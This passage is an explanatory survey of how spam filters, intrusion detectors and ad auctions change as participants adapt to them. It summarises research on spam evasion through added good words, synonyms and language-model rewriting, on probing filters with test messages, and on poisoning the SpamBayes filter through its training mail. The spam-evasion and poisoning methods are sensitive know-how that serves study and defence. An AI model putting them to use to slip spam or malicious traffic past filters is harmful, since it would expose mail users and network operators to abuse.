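# How spam filters, intrusion detectors and ad auctions change when participants react to them

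## How the three systems work and why their participants react

Spam filters, network intrusion detectors and online ad auctions automatically make decisions about what other people send them. A spam filter decides which emails reach an inbox, an intrusion detector flags network traffic that looks like an attack, and an ad auction decides which ads appear on a page and what each advertiser pays. The participants are the people whose messages, traffic, bids or clicks the system judges. They have a stake in its decisions; a spammer, for instance, earns nothing from a message that no one sees. So participants watch how the system decides and change what they send. Many of these systems also learn from what they receive, so the changed behaviour ends up in the data used to build the next version.

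### What each system computes

A statistical spam filter gives each message a score and compares that score with a threshold. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes one such filter, SpamBayes. It breaks a message into tokens, mostly words, and scores each token by how often it occurred in past spam and in past ham (legitimate email). It then combines the token scores into a single score for the message. SpamBayes uses two thresholds to classify messages as ham, unsure or spam.

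Intrusion detectors mostly look for signatures, anomalies, or both. A signature is a pattern in network traffic that matches a known attack. In a 2012 draft of its guide to intrusion detection, NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a signature that matches an email attachment named "freepics.exe". An attacker can get past it by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". An anomaly detector builds a profile of normal traffic over a training period of days or weeks, then flags large departures. If email normally takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the edge of a network during working hours, and one day takes up far more, the detector alerts an administrator. This can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also produces false alarms, for example when a large monthly file transfer takes place that did not occur during the training period.

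To rank advertisers, an ad system multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the ad's predicted click rate, which gives the expected revenue from showing the ad once. Suppose advertiser A bids 40 cents and its ad has a predicted click rate of 5%, while advertiser B bids 60 cents with a predicted rate of 3%. A's ad is worth 2 cents per showing and B's is worth 1.8 cents, so A takes the higher position despite the lower bid. In a generalized second-price auction, each winner pays just enough to stay above the next bidder. A therefore pays 36 cents a click, since 36 cents times 5% is 1.8 cents, the value of B's ad. *UGR* (2026), a paper on ranking in an e-commerce service, describes a production system that uses this auction but ranks ads by a score that combines the ad's value with a recommendation score.

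Google's *Ad Rank* also depends on the quality of the ad and its landing page, the context of the search and a set of minimum thresholds. In a simplified example from Google, five advertisers have ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs a rank of at least 40 to appear above the search results. Only the first two appear there, with the first paying just enough to beat 50 and the second just enough to reach the minimum of 40. An advertiser with no eligible competitor below it pays the reserve price, which is the lowest price the seller will accept for the slot.

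### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A false positive is a harmless item that the system treats as harmful, such as a legitimate email in the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful item that the system lets through. NIST notes that in most cases a change that reduces one kind of error increases the other, so the operator has to choose a balance based on how serious each kind of error is.

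Take a message that is spam with probability $p$, by the filter's own estimate. Write $c_{FP}$ for the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ for the cost of a false negative. Blocking the message has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}.$$

This is a simple case of the rule in *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), assuming that correct decisions bring no loss or gain. If losing a real letter is ten times as bad as having to read a spam message, the filter should block only when $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. For an intrusion detector, a missed intrusion may be worse than a false alarm. If it is fifty times as bad, the detector should raise an alarm whenever $p$ is above 1/51, or about 2%, and its staff will have to look through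 many harmless alerts. According to NIST, many organisations accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer intrusions.

To get a message delivered, a spammer must bring its odds of being spam below the filter's threshold of 10 to 1. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that early spam filters used, treats words as independent pieces of evidence. Each word multiplies the odds of spam by its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. A message with a 97% probability of being spam has odds of about 32 to 1. If the spammer adds a single word that is four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, the odds fall to about 8 to 1 and the filter delivers the message with its sales pitch unchanged. The operator could lower the threshold to 8 to 1, but then any legitimate mail with odds between 8 to 1 and 10 to 1 would also go to the spam folder.

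Ad auctions make errors too, such as predicting too high a click rate, but these show up mainly as lost revenue.

### The feedback loop

Once a system is running, the following cycle can begin:

1. The operator deploys a filter, a detector or an auction with a particular way of deciding.
2. Participants see some of the results (a message that never arrived, a blocked connection, a price) and look for a best response, the action that pays them most given how the system currently decides.
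3. The data change, because the messages, traffic or bids that now arrive are partly a product of the system's own rule.
4. The operator sees more errors or less revenue, and either writes new rules or retrains the system, fitting it again on newer data.
5. Participants react to the new version, and the data change again.

Spam filters and spammers began adapting to each other early. As Dalvi and colleagues recount, naive Bayes filters worked well at first. Spammers then learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When filters began to detect these tricks, spammers turned to new ones. Dalvi and colleagues model this as a game between filter and spammer.

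With malware (hostile software), some of the reaction now happens before an attack starts. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites evidence that developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no scanner flags it. A classifier that is trained only once gradually gets worse at detecting such programs. Operators usually respond by periodically retraining it on a selection of new samples that experts have labeled.

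*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists some of the ways researchers have tried to retrain intrusion detectors. One is to train a new model from scratch as each batch of data arrives. Another is to adjust the existing model a little at a time, and continual learning methods are designed to do this without losing the ability to detect older attacks. This matters when participants react, because an attacker can reuse an old attack if the detector no longer catches it.

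In advertising, the loop runs through the records of which ads users saw. *UGR* points out that these records reflect past bids and past competition as well as users' tastes. A model that simply fits the records will carry the effects of old auctions into new rankings.

Machine learning researchers call changes in data over time concept drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the usual definition as any change in the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ of the items $x$ and their true labels $y$. The loop above is concept drift by that definition, but it has an unusual cause, which is the system itself. Shops send more promotional email in December whichever filter people use, whereas spammers write "fr.ee" for "free" because a filter counts the word "free". Dalvi and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that learning methods for concept drift allow for data that change over time,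 but not for change that is "a function of the classifier itself".

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, distinguish intrinsic drift, which comes from outside the system, from performative drift, in which the distribution of the next data depends on $\theta_t$, the model in use at time $t$. Formal models of the loop start from the same dependence. In performative drift, a prediction can make similar items rarer (a self-defeating loop), as when a filter catches one wording and spammers drop it, or more common (a self-fulfilling loop).

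The distinction matters when an operator tests whether a new filter is better than the old one by running it on last month's mail. This test is reasonable if the only drift is intrinsic and slow. If spammers react, last month's mail contains messages they designed to get past the old filter, so it is a poor guide to what they will send once the new one is running.

The two kinds of drift are also hard to tell apart by watching the data alone. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment in which the system classifies items by an arbitrary pattern for a set period and then swaps the labels. If participants are reacting to the predictions, the number of items in each region of the data should rise or fall with the label there, whereas intrinsic drift should not follow the swaps. In simulations, the method detected reactions more reliably when each label stayed in place longer, and it raised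 false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs without reactions. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data and on three datasets to which they had added the reactions themselves. On live email, the filter would have to block some legitimate messages and deliver some spam on purpose.

### Evasion and poisoning

Participants who want a wrong decision have two basic methods, evasion and poisoning. Evasion means changing an item so that the current system misjudges it, as with the renamed attachment or the spam with an extra innocent word. Poisoning means supplying data that the system will learn from, so that its later decisions are wrong. NIST (2025) distinguishes the two by timing, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment.

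Retraining defends against evasion, but it also makes poisoning possible. The anomaly detectors in the 2012 NIST draft are an example. A static profile of normal traffic goes out of date as the network changes. A dynamic profile stays current because the detector keeps adjusting it, but an attacker can start with small amounts of malicious activity and increase them so slowly that the detector treats the activity as normal. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, make the same point about any system that learns continuously. An adversary has a chance to shape how the system's decisions change, and gradual attacks of this sort may be hard to detect. Drift detectors are possible targets too. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks on malware classifiers work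 differently against the drift detectors that accompany them, so a defender cannot assume that a test of one covers the other.

Barreno and colleagues also proposed classifying attacks by the answers to three questions, a scheme that later work has largely kept. The examples in the table follow those given for an intrusion detector in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008).

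| Question | Possible answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker influence training? | A *causative* attack does. An *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the system already makes. | Causative: an attacker sends harmless traffic that resembles a virus. The detector retrains on it and later fails to block the virus. |
| Which errors does the attacker want? | An *integrity* attack seeks false negatives. An *availability* attack seeks enough errors, usually false positives, to disrupt normal use. | Availability: a merchant tricks a detector into blocking sales traffic to a competitor's web store. |
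| How narrow is the aim? | A *targeted* attack concerns one item or a few. An *indiscriminate* attack concerns a broad class. | Targeted: an intruder has one particular program to get past the detector, and no other will do. |

The three questions have two answers each, which gives eight classes of attack, though the third question is a matter of degree. Most people now call causative attacks poisoning. Exploratory attacks include evasion, and also probing, where the attacker sends test items to find the system's decision boundary. Huang and colleagues later added a third answer to the second question, privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from the system. They also observed that the known attacks by real spammers tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, meaning evasion. This may be because evasion benefits the spammer as soon as one message gets through, while poisoning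 does so only after the filter has trained on the attacker's data.

### Intruders and bidders

Barreno's classification assumes an attacker, and his analysis mostly treats the contest as zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. This fits an intruder, who wants the detector to fail, but it fits an advertiser badly. An advertiser wants the auction to keep running so that it can buy ad slots, and would like a better position or a lower price. *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026) makes the standard assumption that advertisers, given the rules for who gets which slot and who pays what, submit the bids that maximise their own expected utility.

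Advertisers can change an auction's data just by responding to its payment rule, without attacking the system. Advertiser A in the earlier example bids 40 cents a click and pays 36. It gains nothing by cutting its bid to 37 cents, because it would still pay 36. If winners paid their own bids instead, the same cut would save A 3 cents a click and leave it in the same position, so A would have good reason to make it. The seller's records would then show lower bids, although a click was worth as much to A as before. An analyst who used those bids to measure what clicks are worth would be wrong.

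The spammer and the bidder both choose their best response to the rule in force, and the system records only that response. The remedies differ because the operator of a spam filter would be happy to see spammers give up, while the seller of ads needs bidders to stay and so has to look for rules under which their self-interest reduces revenue less. Both participants also have limits on how far they will go. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Some participants fall in between. A shop that rewords its newsletter to keep it out of the spam folder has a bidder's motives, but its edits may be hard for the filter to distinguish from a spammer's.

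## A spam filter and a spammer who take turns

### From hand-written rules to word counts

Early spam filters mostly used lists of patterns that people wrote by hand. Microsoft's Outlook 2000 email program came with 58 of them, including one for messages whose text contained ",000", "!!" and "$". In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) tested these patterns on 1,099 messages that one of them had received. The patterns caught 53% of the spam, and about 5% of the messages they flagged were legitimate. People also had to keep updating such lists because the topics and wording of spam changed.

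In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending about six months on rules of this kind. Simple ones worked surprisingly well. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. But the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail, so he tried counting words instead. He collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and computed the probability that a message containing a given word was spam. He doubled the counts from legitimate mail to make false positives rarer. For each new message, the filter combined the probabilities of the fifteen words furthest from a neutral 0.5 and treated the message as spam if the result was above 0.9. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked nothing legitimate. Graham later told USENIX, a computing association, that earlier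 Bayesian filters had existed but had not worked very well.

Graham expected spam to change in response, but he thought a statistical filter could keep up because it learns from new spam. If spammers write a word with a zero in place of the letter "o", the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, since honest senders hardly ever use it. He also wanted each user to have a filter trained on their own mail, which would make it harder for a spammer to write one message that gets past every filter.

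Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how spammers and filters reacted to each other. When filters checked only the headers, they could easily catch phrases like "MAKE MONEY FAST!" in the subject line. Filters then began scanning the body for words like "viagra", and spammers started writing "v.ia.g.ra" or splitting words with meaningless HTML tags that the reader would not see. Some filters then removed the stray punctuation and tags before scanning, and counted them as further evidence of spam. To defeat word counts, spammers padded their messages with ordinary English words and nonsense words, often where the reader would hardly notice them.

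### The spammer's cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues worked out how a rational spammer would do this, and how a filter should respond. Their filter is naive Bayes in logarithms, so each word adds to a score instead of multiplying the odds. Write $+$ for spam, $-$ for ham and $x_i$ for the $i$th feature of message $x$, for example whether a certain word appears in it. The message's log-odds score is

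$$L(x)=\ln\frac{P(+)}{P(-)}+\sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}.$$

Let $U(a,b)$ be the filter's utility when it decides $a$ and the truth is $b$. Blocking has the higher expected utility when

$$L(x)>\ln\frac{U(-,-)-U(+,-)}{U(+,+)-U(-,+)}.$$

In one of their settings, a correct decision is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a false positive −10. The threshold is then $\ln(11/2)=\ln 5.5$, or about 1.7, which corresponds to odds of 5.5 to 1. The penalties for errors alone would give odds of 10 to 1, but the threshold is lower here because correct decisions also count.

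The spammer gains 20 if a spam gets through and pays for each change to it. Let $W_i(x_i,x_i')$ be the price of changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, and let $L_i$ be that feature's contribution to the score. The spammer looks for the disguised message $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\sum_i W_i(x_i,x_i')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\left[L_i(x_i)-L_i(x_i')\right]\ \ge\ L(x)-\text{threshold}.$$

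If the cheapest disguise costs less than 20, the spammer uses it. Otherwise the spam goes out unchanged.

Suppose a spam message has log-odds of 5.0, so the spammer must lower its score by 3.3 to reach the threshold. Adding a word costs 1, and the spammer knows some words that occur in 2% of ham and 1% of spam. Each of these lowers the score by about 0.7. Four would lower it by only 2.8, but five lower it by 3.5, to 1.5, which is below the threshold. The disguise costs 5 and brings in 20. Even nineteen words would be worth adding, enough to disguise a spam message with log-odds of about 15.

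When every added word carries the same penalty for the spammer, the spammer can add the most helpful words first. When the penalties differ, finding the smallest total penalty is as hard as the knapsack problem (choosing the best set of items under a weight limit), for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in all cases. Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to small steps, which makes the problem manageable and can get as close to the minimum as desired.

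### The filter's reply

The adversary-aware filter assumes that the spammer has done exactly this calculation. For each message it works out which original spams the spammer would have turned into that message, and adds up their probabilities. If $A(x)$ is the message the spammer sends when starting from $x$, the filter replaces $P(x'\mid +)$ with

$$P_A(x'\mid +)=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid +).$$

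The disguised spam has a score of 1.5. Removing any one of its five added words raises the score to 2.2, above the threshold, so each word could be part of a disguise. Each of these words occurs in 1% of spam and is absent from the other 99%, so the filter estimates that a version of the message without that word is 99 times as likely among original spams as the version with it. Adding the probabilities of the five versions that each lack one word to that of the message itself gives 496 times the old probability. This raises the log-odds by about 6.2, to 7.7, and the filter blocks the message. Counting originals that lacked several of the words would raise the score further, but Dalvi and colleagues found that counting only single changes worked well in practice.

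The same reasoning leads the filter to deliver some undisguised messages that look like spam. A spammer with a message at 5.0 could profitably disguise it, so the filter assigns a spam probability of zero to any message that arrives in that form and delivers it. This helps legitimate mail that looks like spam, which Dalvi and colleagues give as the reason why false positives fell. It also lets through undisguised spam from spammers who don't know about adding words.

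### Results on the Ling-Spam collection

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They tried three kinds of disguise: adding words at a penalty to the spammer of 1 per word, adding words at a penalty of 0.1 per character, and replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a penalty of 1 per replacement. The table gives the results with a false-positive penalty of 10.

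| Spammer's disguise | Spam missed, plain filter | Ham blocked, plain filter | Spam missed, adversary-aware filter | Ham blocked, adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

When the spammer added words, the plain filter missed all 481 spams. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, one fewer than the plain filter missed when the spam was undisguised. When the spammer used synonyms instead, the plain filter missed fewer spams, but the adversary-aware filter improved on it by less and still missed 34%. With a false-positive penalty of 1,000, both filters were more cautious about marking messages as spam. The adversary-aware filter then missed 164 of the spams with added words, and the plain filter still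 missed all of them.

The differences in missed spam are large, but the false-positive counts differ by only one or two messages. Even a filter that makes no errors on 2,412 legitimate messages could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 1 in 800, which would be too high for anyone who thinks losing a legitimate message is a thousand times as bad as reading a spam.

### Why the repeated game never settles

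So far each side has moved once. Dalvi and colleagues next let the filter and the spammer take turns. They did not compute a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own, because that would take exact knowledge of how probable every possible message is, which neither side has. They did prove that an equilibrium exists if every possible disguise either costs one unit or is impossible.

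In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and chooses the best disguise against that model. The filter then responds to the disguise. The next round starts from a new naive Bayes model, trained on that round's messages and the filter's decisions on them. When Dalvi and colleagues ran this game on Ling-Spam, with the spammer disguising messages by adding words, the filter's average utility kept alternating between two values.

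The cause is that the good words take turns too. Imagine that "workshop" is common in the linguistics messages and rare in spam:

1. The spammer adds "workshop" to the spam, because it lowers the score.
2. The next model is fitted to mail in which much of the spam contains "workshop". The word no longer lowers the score.
3. The spammer drops "workshop" and adds other words.
4. The following model is fitted to mail in which "workshop" again appears almost only in ham. The word lowers the score once more, and the spammer goes back to it.

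The model that guides the spammer is fitted only to the latest round, so it does not reflect the trick from the round before. The spammer also chooses a best response to the last model without considering how retraining will change it. Keeping some spam from earlier rounds in the training set might stop the words from coming back, but Dalvi and colleagues did not test this. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round. Dalvi and colleagues left open when such games converge.

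### How a spammer can find the right words

Dalvi's spammer knows the filter's word probabilities exactly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called this unrealistic and measured how well a spammer could do without such knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labeled as spam or legitimate. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy training sets the weights to separate spam from legitimate messages as well as possible. Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes.

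A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words will help. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. Lowd and Meek's explanation is that the filters had learned from earlier spam, much of which was padded with random words. Common English words worked better, but it usually took more than 1,000 of them to get a typical spam through. Words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked best, and a spammer can find them by counting words in public archives.

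A spammer with an account behind the filter can also send test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek's method starts with a legitimate message that passes and a spam message that does not. It changes the legitimate message into the spam one word at a time until the filter's decision flips. The filter barely classifies this message as spam, so adding a single good word will get it delivered. The spammer tests each word in the dictionary separately by adding it to the message, and lists the ones that work. A longer version also compares the good words to find the strongest.

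The table shows how many added words got half of the currently blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from public archives | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was much easier to get past with test messages. It gives some words very large weights, so a spammer who finds those words needs only a few of them. When Lowd and Meek retrained it to keep the weights smaller, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

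Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

These word lists are meant for use on many spams. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies how to disguise one particular spam with as few changes as possible, which is closer to the problem that Dalvi's spammer solves. The spammer again begins with a legitimate message that passes. The algorithm undoes any difference from the spam that isn't needed to pass, and replaces two differences with one wherever the message still passes. When no such step is left, the disguise has at most twice as many changes as the smallest possible one. If a disguise less than half the size existed, at least one of its changes would help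 the message pass more than the two weakest current changes combined, and the algorithm would have made that swap.

In 1,000 trials for each filter and word list, the results were better than this guarantee. More than half of the disguises had at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst had 50% more. With a list of 23,000 words, the median disguise for naive Bayes had 23 changes and took 261,000 test messages. A list of 1,000 common words cut the test messages to 25,000 but raised the number of changes to 34. The method could not start in 16% of the trials against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, because swapping words in the body never changed the filter's decision.

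So a spammer can find a disguise close to the best one without knowing the filter, but doing so takes a lot of test messages. The 23 changes are also slightly more than Dalvi's spammer would be willing to make. Under Dalvi's assumptions, roughly half of the Hotmail spam would not be worth disguising against naive Bayes.

### What retraining does to added words

Lowd and Meek considered several defences in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* and found only frequent retraining effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can hide good words in plausible paragraphs copied from the web. It could deliberately give some wrong answers to mislead a spammer who is testing it, but the spammer can repeat each test and average the results, and the wrong answers also harm ordinary users.

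To test it, they split 10,000 recent messages in half. In one half they disguised the spam with random picks from a list of 1,000 good words, adding words until the message passed and giving up after 100. They added this half to the original training data, counted it several times to give it more weight, and retrained both filters. They then disguised the spam in the other half the same way and measured how much of it the filters blocked.

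Before retraining, the attack cut the spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% with a list of the first good words found, and by 87% with a list of the best ones. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less spam in both cases. After retraining, both filters blocked within 1.4% as much disguised spam as they had blocked before the attack.

Lowd and Meek describe these experiments as preliminary, and the test favored the filters in two ways. They chose the weight for the new messages that worked best on the test data. More importantly, the spammer kept using the old word list after the filter had changed, whereas in Dalvi's repeated game the spammer would have switched to new words. Lowd and Meek write that they assume, and hope, that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists, but they did not test this. They did keep the original 500,000 messages in the training data,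 so their filters still learned from older mail, unlike the models in Dalvi's game. Retraining also relies on the spammer not poisoning the training mail.

### Synonyms against working filters

Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues (2007), in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, tested synonym substitution against filters that people were using. They took 100 recent spams, removed all headers except the subject line, and had a program replace suspicious words with WordNet synonyms that a trained filter scored as less indicative of spam. DSPAM, an open-source filter, missed 25 of the 100 spams before the substitution and 53 after it. SpamAssassin, also open source, went from 25 misses to 31, and Gmail from 15 to 23.

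DSPAM relies mainly on its word statistics, while SpamAssassin adds up points from many different checks and calls a message spam at 5 points. A single link to a known spam site could add more than 10 points. The most innocent wording took off only about 2.6, so rewording could not get a message with such a link past the filter. Ling-Spam has no equivalent check, which is one reason to expect Dalvi's figure of 408 missed spams out of 481 to overstate how much spam synonyms would get past a working filter.

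A language model can rewrite whole sentences. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase spams that SpamAssassin had caught. The filter passed 9.4% of the rewritten spams when they kept most of the original headers, and 73.7% when they cut the headers to a few basic fields. Rewriting cost about 0.17 cents per email. They also tried swapping individual words, using a fixed list of more than 750 "spammy" words and milder alternatives, and at most 0.4% of those messages passed. The list was not based on how the filter weighted each word, whereas Dalvi's spammer chose every synonym by its effect on the score.

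The 73.7% figure comes from 137 of the spam messages that SpamAssassin caught in their original form, 101 of which got through after rewriting. Without the full headers, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam before anyone had rewritten it. Josten and Weis also note that the spam was almost 20 years old, and that its age and the choice of filter may explain part of the result.

### What the test collections leave out

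Spam is easy to collect and share, but few people will publish their private letters, so Ling-Spam takes its legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, its compilers acknowledged that these messages keep more closely to one topic than most people's mail does, but said the collection could support useful preliminary conclusions until better collections were available. The linguistics vocabulary may make legitimate messages unusually easy for a filter to recognize. Most people also get mail from shops and banks, which a filter is more likely to mistake for spam because some of it reads like advertising. The compilers also removed HTML and attachments, so tricks like hiding tags inside words cannot appear in the collection.

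The mix of messages is also fixed, with spam making up 16.6% of Ling-Spam, whereas Fawcett cites one user whose daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. He warns that the filter that performs best at one share may not perform best at another. He also notes that the public research collections of the time lacked reliable dates, so they could not show how spam changed. Every move by the spammer in Dalvi's repeated game was therefore calculated, and the alternation between two values describes that simulated spammer. The Hotmail data are much larger and have dates, but the test messages cover only eight days. Lowd and Meek also set their filters to block 10% of the legitimate mail, a rate they attribute partly to mistakes in the volunteers' labels.

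Old spam collections stay in use for a long time. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) uses three of them, including one from 2007, to test attacks on modern neural-network filters.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) studied how real spammers reacted over a longer period in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran only the content-checking rules from six releases of SpamAssassin, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spams from 1998 to 2010. Each release's new rules matched less and less of the later spam, except for those in the 2009 release, which was probably too recent to show a decline. Some tricks nearly disappeared once a rule existed for them. For example, subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%. Other tricks became more common despite the rules, such as illegal characters in the subject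 line, which rose from 1% to 5%.

The data also offer weak evidence of Dalvi's alternation. The rules in the 2007 release were the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Their share rose again in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers may have gone back to an old tactic because the newest release was worse at catching it. This happened only once in several years, and spammers may have had other reasons for it. The collection contains no legitimate mail, so it can't be used to measure how many false positives the new rules caused.

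The data fit less well with a single spammer who always makes the best reply. Guerra and colleagues found several generations of spam circulating in every year. By the end of the period, about 20% of spam was still of a kind that even the old releases mostly caught. They think these messages name products like Viagra without any disguise. Dalvi's adversary-aware filter assumes that nobody sends such a message if they could easily disguise it, so it would deliver some of the easiest spam to recognise.

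## Poisoning the SpamBayes filter through its training mail

Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defence against added words. But retraining gives spammers a second way to attack the filter, because they write some of the mail it is trained on. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail. SpamBayes, which classifies mail by word statistics alone, had been downloaded more than 700,000 times.

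A spammer might poison the filter to make it block so much legitimate mail that its user turns it off and sees the spam again. A company bidding for a contract might poison the customer's filter to make it hide competitors' bids.

### From word counts to a verdict

SpamBayes first gives each word $w$ a raw score between 0 (ham) and 1 (spam). Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training mail, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ the numbers that contain the word. The raw score is

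$$P(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

This is the word's frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in ham. A word that is equally common in spam and ham gets a score of 0.5.

Raw scores for rare words are unreliable, so the filter pulls them towards a default value $x$. If $N(w)$ training messages contain the word, the adjusted score is

$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,P(w)}{s+N(w)},$$

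as if the filter had already seen the word in $s$ extra messages with an average score of $x$. For a word in hundreds of messages, this changes almost nothing.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes at most 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the $n$ words that remain using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests:

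$$I=\frac{1+H-S}{2},\qquad H=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\ln f(w)\Big).$$

Here $\chi^2_{2n}(\cdot)$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, and $S$ is $H$ with $1-f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. Many low-scoring words push $H$ towards 0, and many high-scoring words do the same to $S$. A typical ham message therefore has $I$ near 0, and a typical spam message has $I$ near 1. If a message contains strong evidence in both directions, $H$ and $S$ are both near 0 and $I$ is about 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if $I$ is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

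According to Nelson and colleagues, an unsure verdict on a legitimate message is nearly as bad for the user as a false positive. The user has to search for legitimate messages if unsure mail goes to its own folder, or read through spam if it goes to the inbox.

### Why correctly labelled spam can corrupt the filter

The attacker in these experiments can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers, and the filter always trains on the attacker's messages as spam. That label is correct for the message as a whole, but the filter counts it against every word in the message. An attacker can therefore fill a spam message with ordinary words to make the filter treat those words as signs of spam.

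If an attacker adds 101 messages that all contain a certain word to a mailbox with 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, the change in the word's raw score depends on how common the word was before. The table shows the change for four words.

| Word originally found in | Raw score before | Raw score after 101 attack messages | Attack messages needed to reach about 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ham, 0 spam | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1 |
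| 20 ham, 2 spam | 0.09 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 200 ham, 20 spam | 0.09 | 0.37 | 188 |
| 1,000 ham, 100 spam | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1,125 |

The last three words start with the same score, but the attack turns only the rarest of them into evidence of spam. In general, a word that occurs in a fraction $h$ of ham and a smaller fraction $p$ of spam becomes neutral after

$$a=\frac{N_S\,(h-p)}{1-h}$$

attack messages. A common word has a long record that the attacker must outweigh, whereas a rare one has hardly any.

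Suppose a letter has ten words that count toward its message score, each scoring 0.09. Without the small adjustment for rare words, the message score is close to 0, so the filter delivers the letter. If five of the words score 0.83 and five score 0.37 after the attack, the message score rises to about 0.8 and the filter marks the letter as unsure. If seven score 0.83 and three score 0.37, the message score is above 0.9 and the letter goes to the spam folder.

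Getting such messages into the training mail is not hard. Some organisations retrain on everything they receive. Others train only on hand-labeled messages, but the attacker's mail is spam, so it would be correctly labeled and still enter the training set. If the filter trains only on its mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter misclassifies, which Nelson and colleagues think may be possible. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, notes that poison of this general kind, with labels that fit the examples, survives inspections that would immediately expose a false label.

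Nelson and colleagues also worked out which words an attacker should include. Adding one word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding more words therefore never weakens the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word, and a dictionary comes close to that. An attacker who wants to block one particular message needs only the words in that message.

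### A dictionary in every message

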